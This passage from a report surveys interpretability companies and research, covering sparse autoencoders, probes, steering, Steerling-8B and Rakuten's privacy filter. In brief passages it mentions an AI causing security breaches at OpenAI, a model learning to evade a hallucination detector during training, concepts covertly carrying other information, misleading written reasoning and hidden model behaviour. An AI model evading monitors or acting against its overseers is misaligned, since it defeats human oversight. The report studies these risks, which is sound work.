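The three measures test different things, and none is mistaken. The first tests whether the attributions predict what happens when one input changes. The second, sufficiency, tests whether the named inputs are enough to support the score by themselves, and the third, comprehensiveness, tests whether the score depends on them. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" means only that an explanation's claim about the model is correct, and that a list of attributions does not specify what that claim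 is. The user has to decide that from the purpose of the explanation.

Zest AI checks its stated reasons with a test similar to comprehensiveness. It replaces the variables behind a reason and checks that the applicant's score improves. The last row of the table shows how little such a test can prove. The attributions in that row do best on comprehensiveness, even though their two top-ranked inputs don't include the first input, which has by far the largest effect on its own.

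Regulation B requires accurate reasons for refusing credit, but neither the regulation nor its commentary specifies how to count the effects of factors acting together. A vendor can therefore report a good result on one measure of faithfulness while a rival's explanation, which gives different reasons for the same refusal, does better on another.

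## Goodfire, Guide Labs and Resect AI: explaining a model from its internals

Feature attribution relates a model's output to its inputs and mostly leaves out the steps in between. Goodfire, Guide Labs and Resect AI work on those steps. Their software reads a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and can change them. TruEra's founders did something similar in 2018 when they ranked the units of an image network by influence. But a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so the newer method looks for patterns spread over many units.

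### Finding internal features

A language model reads text as tokens, and each layer computes a list of numbers for each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers. The model has to represent far more than 4,096 concepts, so it apparently stores each one as a pattern across many numbers, and each number belongs to many patterns. Researchers call these patterns internal features.

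To find these features, researchers first run the model over a large collection of text and record the activations at one layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for a billion tokens take up about eight terabytes at two bytes per number.

They then train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features. Its encoder turns a token's activations, h, into a much longer list, z, in which most entries are zero. Its decoder tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

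z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one internal feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the feature's direction, meaning the pattern it adds to the activations. Training adjusts the weights W and b to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second penalizes active features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Akur8's pricing software balances accuracy against a penalty in a similar way. Researchers also fix the length of the decoder's columns, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging the columns.

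A made-up layer with two activations shows how the penalty on total strength works. The autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and a token's activations are (3, 4). Three units of the first feature plus four of the second rebuild these activations exactly, with a total strength of 7. Five units of the third feature do the same with a total strength of 5, so training favours the third feature. If that feature is active on phone numbers, the autoencoder has found a concept that neither activation shows by itself.

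The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate the third feature's strength. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when that strength is 4.5 instead of 5. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features. In the example, an encoder that uses the three directions as its weights computes strengths of 3, 4 and 5. If it keeps only the 5, the decoder rebuilds the activations exactly.

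Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes an autoencoder of the newer type, which the company trained on layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B with English and Japanese web text. It has 32,768 features, eight times the number of activations in that layer.

### Labelling a feature and testing the label

The autoencoder identifies its features only by number. To name one, researchers collect the passages in which it is most active and ask a person or another language model what they have in common. Named features have uses beyond explaining the model. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes using them to analyse large collections of text, because having a language model annotate every text is expensive and the results can depend on the wording of the prompt.

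A feature's label is a guess based on a selection of examples. A feature that is most active on "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" might represent refusal, apology or the start of a formal reply.

Steering can test the guess. Researchers add a multiple of the feature's direction, d, to the activations and let the model carry on from there:

h′ = h + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. If the feature stands for refusal, strengthening it should make the model decline harmless requests, and weakening it should make the model answer some requests it would otherwise have declined. If weakening the feature removes the apology but the model still refuses, the label was wrong.

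The researchers must choose α carefully, because a small value may do nothing and a large one can make the model write nonsense. Some concepts don't fit a single direction. Suppose a model arranges the months in a circle. A straight push from January towards July passes through the middle of the circle, where there is no month. Goodfire's researchers have studied how models lay out concepts in such shapes. *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Goodfire's technology chief, Dan Balsam, covers how they use this work to improve steering.

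### One refusal, explained both ways

Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot, "How do I kill a frozen Python process?", and the chatbot refuses. The programmer only wants to stop a program that has hung. The chatbot's developer wants to know why it refused.

An attribution method compares the request with a baseline, such as a sentence of neutral words. In this invented case, the log-odds of a refusal are −3 for the baseline (a 5% chance) and 2 for the request (88%). The method divides the difference of 5 among the words, giving 5.2 to "kill", 0.3 to "Python", −0.5 to "process" and 0 to the rest. The developer learns that "kill" was responsible, but not how the model interpreted it. The model might, for example, have taken "Python" to mean a snake and treated the request as a question about killing one.

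With a sparse autoencoder, the developer can look at which internal features are active when the model reads "kill". Two stand out, with the labels "harming an animal" and "harming a person". The developer suppresses each in turn and runs the request again:

| Change to the activations | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Suppress "harming an animal" | 86% |
| Suppress "harming a person" | 12% |

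The proposed explanation is that the model treated the request as one about hurting a person. Hurting a person is an intermediate concept that appears nowhere in the request, and the developer can alter it. The developer could train the model on more questions in which programmers use violent words, or permanently weaken the feature that represents the concept. Before weakening it permanently, the developer should test the change on dangerous requests. If the chatbot then explains how to hurt someone, the feature was also preventing harmful answers.

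The developer can also test the attribution by changing "kill" to "stop" and running the request again. This would confirm that the word matters but would not show how the model interpreted it.

An explanation from the model's internals is less complete than one from Shapley values, which always add up to the whole difference between the model's output and the baseline. The effects of suppressing separate features need not add up to that difference. An autoencoder also never reconstructs the activations perfectly, so part of the reason for a refusal may lie in what it leaves out.

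### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. The simplest kind is a logistic regression, with activations in place of a credit model's input variables. Its output might be the probability that a token belongs to someone's address. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples and don't need an autoencoder. For Llama 3.1 8B, a logistic regression probe has 4,097 numbers to fit, whereas the encoder and decoder of Goodfire's autoencoder have about 270 million. If a company is already running the model, adding a probe costs almost nothing.

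The developer has to decide in advance what a probe should look for. A probe for addresses would not have revealed that the chatbot had confused a computer process with a person. A probe can also detect information that the model holds but doesn't use, so the developer still has to change the activations to find out whether that information affects the output.

Probes can also show when a model's written reasoning is misleading. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* describes models that had in effect settled on an answer but kept writing out their reasoning. Using probes to stop them early saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. Fiddler's and Arize's traces would include such reasoning.

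### What Goodfire sells

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in 2024. According to the company's first funding announcement, Ho and Balsam came from RippleMatch, a recruiting startup Ho had founded, and McGrath had set up the mechanistic interpretability team at DeepMind. *Goodfire Ember* (Balsam, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the company's first platform for working with a model's internals.

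Goodfire's current product is Silico. The company's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes it as a workspace where an AI agent plans and runs experiments on a customer's model and reports the results. According to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, the agent can use probes, sparse autoencoders, tests of cause and effect, and methods that trace behaviour to training data. Silico costs business customers $1,000 per user per month, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Research projects staffed by Goodfire's own engineers can easily cost more than a million dollars.

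Silico is for organisations that train or adapt their own models, a much smaller group than the companies that rent a language model and might buy monitoring from Arize. Many of Goodfire's partners are scientific. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names the Arc Institute, which studies biology, along with the Mayo Clinic, Microsoft and Prima Mente, which built a model of epigenetic data (chemical marks that affect how genes work). The company reports these results, among others:

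| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Arc Institute's Evo 2, for genomes | Internal features that match known biology, including protein structure |
| Prima Mente's epigenetic model | A new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease |
| EchoJEPA, for ultrasound videos of the heart | Features that reflect real motion and anatomy |
| A model that proposes new materials | About 30% more viable candidates |
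| A language model | 58% fewer hallucinations |

The Evo 2 work, published in *Nature*, is the best-supported explanation because biologists already knew where many of the structures were and could check the model's features against them. The Alzheimer's result is more ambitious. Goodfire calls it the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data). Doctors can test the biomarker on new patients, but its success would not prove that Goodfire had correctly explained how the model arrived at it.

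In the last two rows, Goodfire used a model's internals to improve it. The company says its method for reducing hallucinations cost about one-ninetieth as much per intervention as using another language model as a judge, and did not lower scores on standard benchmarks. Its customers may therefore care more about getting a better model than about the explanation, as Zest AI's customers seem to.

### The filter for Rakuten

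Goodfire's most detailed published customer result comes from its work for Rakuten, the Japanese internet company. Rakuten wanted to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses out of customers' English and Japanese messages to its AI agents before any further processing. Goodfire could not train the filter on real messages for privacy reasons, so it used artificial ones written by a language model.

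Goodfire ran Llama 3.1 8B alongside the main model and trained several classifiers to label every token as one of the four kinds of personal information or as none of them. Some used the activations directly, and others used features from the sparse autoencoder. The researchers then tested the classifiers on real Rakuten messages, which varied more in length and format than the artificial ones.

The classifiers that used the autoencoder's features generalized better to the real messages. This surprised the researchers, because most earlier work had found no such advantage. They suggest that the cause may be the large difference between artificial and real messages, or the amount of Japanese, which Llama does not officially support. The features brought no improvement on English alone.

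Goodfire also compared its best probe with the common practice of asking a language model to find the personal information. Llama 3.1 8B scored 51% when asked directly on F1, which combines the share of real items found with the share of flags that are correct. The probe scored 96% using the same model's activations. Larger models did about as well as the probe when asked directly, but GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much. Goodfire's page for prospective customers, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, gives the lower multiple as 15 instead of 10.

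Goodfire also trained a simpler alternative, the much smaller language model DeBERTa, on the same artificial messages. DeBERTa matched the probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item, and beat it when flagging at least half of an item counted as finding it. Goodfire acknowledges that such a model is the better choice for some customers, but argues that probes are easier to extend. A company can add a probe for medical details, for example, without affecting the ones it already has, whereas retraining DeBERTa for a new task could make it worse at the old ones.

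Goodfire calls Rakuten's deployment of the probe the first known business use of sparse autoencoders to guard a language model. The deployment is good evidence that a model's activations contain useful information that is hard to get by asking the model. It is weaker evidence that activations can explain the model's behavior, because Rakuten needed a filter, which can work well without anyone knowing why it flagged a particular word.

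The winning classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. To find out how much each internal feature contributed to its output, Rakuten would have to explain the classifier too, using a method such as TreeSHAP. Goodfire says the features the classifier relied on are very interpretable, but it left the results for future work.

### Goodfire and OpenAI

Investors have valued Goodfire much more highly than most of the older explanation companies. Anthropic took part in Goodfire's second funding round, worth $50 million, according to Goodfire's *Announcing our $50M Series A*. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reported that Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. That brought its total funding to about $209 million.

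OpenAI later considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over five times what Dynatrace agreed to pay for Arize. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with the startup several times in the summer of 2026. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable in another role.

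A trace can list the commands an AI agent ran during a breach. OpenAI presumably wanted to know what inside the model led it to run them, which is closer to what Goodfire offers.

OpenAI and Goodfire agreed on a smaller arrangement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will place researchers inside OpenAI. The others are Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which test AI systems for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. Goodfire's researchers will use its platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug them during training. This gives Goodfire access to activations that OpenAI's ordinary customers never see, even though OpenAI's rival Anthropic has invested in Goodfire.

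OpenAI presents the programme as independent assessment, but its own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's findings and will use them to make the models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Goodfire will also publish findings as the work proceeds, so outsiders should be able to judge some of it.

Other researchers have criticised the programme's limits. In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. These limits matter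 less for research on activations than for a study of how OpenAI makes decisions, but a researcher who finds a strange internal feature may still need to ask the people who trained the model where it came from.

### Guide Labs: a language model with named concepts

Julius Adebayo, lead author on the randomisation test for saliency maps, is co-founder and chief executive of Guide Labs. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024) argues that reverse-engineering finished models has produced plausible-looking explanations but no systems that people can reliably understand and steer. He proposes instead making models readable from the start, as Equifax and Akur8 do for credit and insurance.

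On 23 February 2026 Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. The company's *Steerling-8B* (2026) claims that the model can trace any token it writes to the relevant parts of the prompt, to concepts that people understand and to its training data. Most language models write one token after another, but Steerling is a diffusion model, which starts with masked or scrambled text and fills it in over several rounds.

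According to an outside reader's post on the forum site GreaterWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, the model's activations pass through something like a sparse autoencoder just before it chooses its words. During training, feedback also pushes the entries in this layer to match concepts that people have already labelled. Guide Labs therefore assigns meanings to many features before training, whereas Goodfire has to guess what a feature means afterward.

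If the words depend only on this layer, each word's score is a sum of contributions from concepts, as in a credit scorecard. Suppose that Steerling receives the question about the frozen Python process and gives "Sorry" a score of 4.0 as the first word of its reply. The concept "refusal" contributes 3.0, "apology" 0.6 and "violence" 0.4. Setting "refusal" to zero lowers the score to exactly 1.0, which anyone can calculate without a separate attribution method. But the sum does not show why "refusal" was active. That depends on the earlier layers, which are as hard to interpret as those of any other neural network.

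The forum post's more basic objection is that training the model to match the labels could make it look interpretable without giving the concepts any real influence on its decisions. If every word's score has to pass through the concepts, they must have some influence, but their names could still mislead. The model might learn to use small changes in the "apology" concept to carry information about something else, because this helps it predict text and the training penalises it only slightly. Goodfire faces a similar risk when it uses a model's internals to train away hallucinations, since the model could learn to evade the detector while still making things up. Measuring hallucinations with a method not used in the training would reveal this.

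Guide Labs' main evidence for the concepts comes from changing them. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), the company takes a prompt that leads the model to write instructions for explosive devices, finds the concepts behind the answer and suppresses them while the model is running. Its *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* gives more examples in which suppression removed an unwanted concept. These examples show that the concepts can affect what the model writes. A customer would also want to know how often the dangerous answer still gets through, and whether the model can still help a chemistry student.

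The company also disputes the idea that readable models must perform worse. Guide Labs trained Steerling on 1.35 trillion tokens and says it performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, its technical report, says that the model's internal representations matched human concepts better as training grew in scale. If this continues in much larger models, it would answer Rudin's doubts about whether readable models could handle text. However, the comparison with other models doesn't isolate the concepts' effect on performance, because those models also differ in design and data quality. Isolating it would require training two versions of the same model on the same text, one with the concepts and one without.

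Guide Labs differs most from attribution vendors in its claim that it can trace an answer to its training data. A publisher could use this to check whether its articles contributed to an answer, and a hospital could check whether medical advice came from a textbook or a forum. The technical report describes retrieving training data similar to the output. This helps find the origin of a mistake, but a similar passage may have had no effect on the answer, and many other passages could have taught the model the same thing. The direct test is to retrain the model without the passage, which would be extremely expensive with more than a trillion tokens.

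This claim is also the hardest for outsiders to check. Guide Labs says its free version is a lighter release that does not directly support tracing to training data, and invites users who want that feature to get in touch. The full set of functions is part of Clarity, a platform the company opened by invitation as a research preview in June 2026, according to Guide Labs' *Introducing Clarity* (2026).

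### Resect AI: stopping a false answer before it appears

Resect AI came out of stealth on 3 September 2026 with $25 million in funding. The Washington state company wants to sell businesses an "accountability layer" that catches and reduces hallucinations while a language model is running, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resect launches with $25M to reduce hallucinations in AI models* (2026). Its most likely customers are companies that are responsible for what a model tells people, such as banks and insurers.

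Monitoring software such as Arize's grades an answer after the model has written it. Resect says its patented technology looks inside the model as it runs and can detect and change the model's behaviour before a hallucination occurs, according to GeekWire. This is possible in principle because most language models write one token at a time, so software can read the activations and intervene before the next token. For example, an insurer's chatbot might be about to guess that a policy covers flood damage. If the model's activations differ between guessing and recalling a fact, a probe could detect the guess, and the software could then steer the model towards saying that it doesn't know.

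Stepping in early also means a false alarm can spoil a good answer. If 50 of 1,000 answers would contain a hallucination, a detector that catches 80% of these and wrongly reacts to 5% of the others would prevent 40 hallucinations and interfere with about 48 correct answers. This may be acceptable if the chatbot only says "I don't know" and passes the customer to an employee. It would be worse if the software pushed the model towards a different answer, which could be wrong. A buyer would therefore need both error rates, measured on its own customers' questions, to judge Resect's claim.

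The buyer also needs an open-weight model or the developer's help, as does anyone who works with activations. Resect is building its business on open-source technology, so it will have to offer customers more than the code, as Arize did with Phoenix.

A log of Resect's interventions could help the insurer show a regulator that it had taken precautions. The log would be less useful for explaining a false answer that got through, because it would show only that the software had detected nothing unusual. The insurer still could not tell the customer why the chatbot had promised cover for the flood.

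## Whether mechanistic explanations pass the same tests

Goodfire's and Guide Labs' products depend on the idea that a pattern in a model's activations can represent a concept the model uses. Researchers have tested this idea much as they tested saliency maps, by checking whether the method still gives plausible results on a network that has learned nothing.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

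In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used the Pythia language models, with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters. They made several untrained versions of each model. One had its weights from before training. Another had random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. A third had random weights but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network. They then trained new sparse autoencoders on every version, using 100 million tokens of text.

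Each autoencoder's score was based on 100 of its features, chosen at random. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature from passages in which the feature was active. It then used the description to judge whether the feature was active on tokens marked in a passage. A high score means that the descriptions predict where the features are active.

The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped on the largest model but were further apart on small ones. When the researchers replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, the scores fell almost to chance. The scoring can therefore detect meaningless input but often can't show whether the model has learned anything.

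A random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, which may explain the result. An autoencoder can find a feature that is active whenever the word "process" appears. The description "the word process" predicts that feature perfectly but reveals nothing about what the network learned in training. Heap and colleagues' data fit this account. In random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer, whereas in trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as features for abstract concepts would.

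This result is less damaging than guided backpropagation's failure on the original randomisation test, because Heap and colleagues trained a new autoencoder for each network, and the features may have been quite different even when the scores were similar. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models. But accurate labels for most features should not be enough to impress a vendor's customer, since an untrained model's features might have them too.

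Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, group this result with similar ones for attribution and probes, and add that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The researchers recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

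### Comparisons with simpler tools

An autoencoder might still be worth training if it did practical jobs better than methods that need less compute. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) by training probes on 113 data sets to detect properties of text from a language model's activations. They chose conditions in which autoencoder features ought to help, such as few training examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. Probes built on these features beat ordinary probes on some data sets, but choosing between the two kinds gave no better results overall than using only ordinary probes.

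Goodfire's filter for Rakuten is one of the exceptions, because it benefited from autoencoder features. Based on the results from the 113 data sets, another customer should probably try a plain probe first.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called *AxBench* that tests steering. Each method had to make one of Google's Gemma 2 models bring a given concept into its answers. A language model then gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was zero if any grade was zero, so a model that wrote about the Golden Gate Bridge instead of the recipe a user wanted would score zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 on average, while steering with sparse autoencoders scored less than 0.2.

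Part of the problem was the choice of features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that a feature active on text about a concept often does little to make the model write about that concept. Choosing features by their effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in March 2025 that it was giving sparse autoencoders less priority. The team had tried to detect harmful requests, including some disguised in ways absent from the training data. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect. Probes limited to one autoencoder feature did not fit the training data, and those limited to about 20 features fitted it but did worse than ordinary probes on the unfamiliar disguises. Ordinary probes also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations,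 so the autoencoder had lost relevant information. The team still considered the method useful for exploring a model or a data set.

Researchers have long complained about how much information autoencoders lose. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer made a model predict text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind broadly agreed but said the loss was hard to convert accurately into computing power. An explanation based on such an autoencoder leaves out whatever the model was doing with the missing information.

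### Several explanations of the same network

Suppose a network has two yes-or-no inputs and outputs yes when exactly one is yes. It might check that at least one input is yes and that they aren't both yes. Or it might separately detect "first but not second" and "second but not first". Both procedures give the same output in every case, so only the network's internals could show which one it uses.

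In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) used this task to train networks small enough to search exhaustively. In one network they found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that gave the right answers by themselves. Each circuit had, on average, more than 500 valid interpretations as a set of logical steps. The researchers also started with procedures and looked for places in the network where changing the activations had the effects each procedure predicted. They found such places for several incompatible procedures.

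Nobody can list all the candidate circuits in a large language model, so it is hard to know how far this result applies to such models. Larger models do many more tasks, which rules out some explanations, but they also have far more parts, which makes others possible.

Sparse autoencoders add another source of disagreement. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features. Lin and Wang retrained the credit model itself with different seeds, so different reasons could each be accurate, but here only the tool that explains the model changed.

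Shapley values do not have this problem, because two lenders that agree on the model, the baseline and the treatment of absent variables must get the same values if they calculate them exactly. They may disagree about those choices, but they can write them down and defend them more easily than a random seed.

### What interventions and newer methods add

Researchers who study a model's internals can test an explanation by changing the activations it describes, while attribution vendors seldom test theirs by intervening on the model. In a 2025 Anthropic study, researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal features for Texas, an intermediate step that an attribution would not have shown because the question did not mention Texas. When they replaced these features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

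This experiment used circuit tracing, which relies on a newer kind of dictionary called a transcoder. While an autoencoder rebuilds the activations it is given, a transcoder learns to imitate what part of the network does to them. This makes it easier to follow one feature's effect on the next. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) favours the newer method.

Anthropic's researchers said circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also traces circuits through a replacement model built from transcoders, and that model's most likely next token matched the original's in about half of cases. Cynthia Rudin's objection to stand-in models therefore applies until someone tests the circuit on the original model, as the Anthropic team did in the Texas example.

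Another reply is that the comparisons by Kantamneni and colleagues and in AxBench used tasks that suit probes, because the concept was specified in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, argue that discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones need different tools. A developer puzzled by a chatbot's refusal to kill a frozen Python process doesn't know which probe to train, and a list of active features can suggest one. This is a good reason to keep autoencoders for exploration, but it gives less support to products that filter or steer for a concept the customer has already named.

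### Cammarata's essay

Until recently, most researchers in this field assumed that individual neurons were too confusing to study. A neuron in a language model computes one number and, when active, adds a fixed pattern to the running total of activations that passes from layer to layer. Researchers usually explained neurons that respond to unrelated things by superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents several concepts in each neuron. Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate those concepts.

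In October 2026, Goodfire's Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish that view, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that it was mostly wrong. The essay returns to Inception v1, an early image network in which he and Chris Olah had found a car detector apparently spread across unrelated dog neurons. He now says that no later part of the network recovers the car information from those neurons, so the network was not storing it there. The network's last layer had seemed almost unreadable, but after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, he finds 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

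Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to how neurons change during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think these strings were unrelated.

His most quoted figures come from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. The audit counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, since each can have its own meaning. Of these, about 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because the models and tools differ, and he acknowledges that the new figures depend on what counts as one job and which weak activations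 are included.

If he is right, some of the problems above become smaller. Everyone who studies a model's neurons starts with the same units, whatever random seed they use, and loses no information to reconstruction. According to Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, the essay also reports that autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons. But an analyst still has to decide which neurons form a circuit and what the circuit computes, so the ambiguity that Méloux, Maniu and colleagues found would remain.

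*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, gives more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its groups of neurons, called experts, for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second model used these to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

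Random text is an easy comparison because a description such as "Colorado" will distinguish a passage about Denver from a recipe, but might not distinguish it from a passage about Utah. A harder test in the same paper replaced a neuron's activations with values simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. The figure covers only strong activations, where the neurons are easiest to describe.

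### How other researchers responded

The essay drew both enthusiasm and doubt. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford, a co-author of AxBench, considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a top model works, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook much. Cammarata himself said that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

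Later tests support parts of the argument. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron adds the word "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Shone did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Dunlap is at Anthropic, which has invested in Goodfire.

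They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so a person could make sense of them, but a complete explanation of one answer might still be long.

Models may also become harder to explain as they grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the 92.2% result comes from one model and repeats the measurement on 23 open models, removing as many neurons from each as possible without raising its error by more than 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token. The largest needed only 21.5%, but it has so many more neurons that this was about twenty times as many. Knowing what each neuron does would not by itself make a calculation with that many parts easy to follow.

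Linsefors (2026) takes a position between the two sides in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects models to compress concepts in the running total, where space is scarce, but not in the neurons, where overlapping concepts would interfere too much. On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons, and methods that read the running total, such as Goodfire's autoencoder for Rakuten, would still have overlapping concepts to separate.

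Another response concerns the choice of test text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that much of the original purpose of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description of a neuron that works on ordinary web text may miss a rare use, which may be the one that matters.

Neurons have proved useful in some practical tests. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered models about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find behaviour that someone had deliberately hidden in a model. Like autoencoders, neurons seem most useful to someone who doesn't yet know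 what to look for.

### Could they explain a refused loan?

Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* names financial decisions as an area that needs tools to trace how a model reached its answer. The tools described here work only on neural networks whose activations the lender can read, which excludes boosted trees and most rented language models. The plausible user is a lender that runs an open-weight language model to read applicants' bank statements.

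In an invented example, an applicant has irregular deposits and several payments to a betting site. The model would refuse the loan with a probability of 80%. The lender finds two active features, suppresses each in turn, and then tries editing the statement itself:

| Change | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Suppress the feature labelled "unstable income" | 35% |
| Suppress the feature labelled "gambling" | 74% |
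| Turn the deposits into a regular salary with the same total | 78% |
| Remove the betting payments | 30% |

The intervention shows that the "unstable income" feature affects the decision. But the edits show that the betting payments caused most of the refusal, so the label is probably wrong. A lender that copied the label into the adverse action notice would give the applicant a false reason, even though the feature had passed a causal test.

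Regulation B requires accurate reasons but does not prescribe how to find them, so a lender could lawfully state a reason it found with an autoencoder if the reason was accurate. None of the studies above tested whether such reasons would be accurate for a lending decision, and a feature's label is currently too weak a basis for a notice. The lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. Anyone who can run the model can address the legal question more directly by editing the application and checking whether the decision changes.

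Internal features could still help the lender decide which edits to try. For example, if a feature linked to the applicant's nationality were active, the lender could look for the shops or transfers that triggered it and test whether they affected the decision. A lender that edited only the obvious items might miss them.

Before relying on a mechanistic method to give the reasons for a refusal, a lender would need evidence that it works on a model whose reasons are already known. Researchers could train such a model on artificial applications, deciding in advance which factors it should use and editing applications to check that it uses them. A separate team could then use the method to recover the principal reasons for each refusal. The method should do at least as well as attribution and direct edits. It should yield the same reasons when the team retrains its autoencoder with another seed,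 and it should not yield equally convincing ones for a network with random weights. Its predictions should also hold for new applicants, especially those with two overlapping problems, such as irregular income and recent self-employment, because several explanations are most likely to fit those cases.
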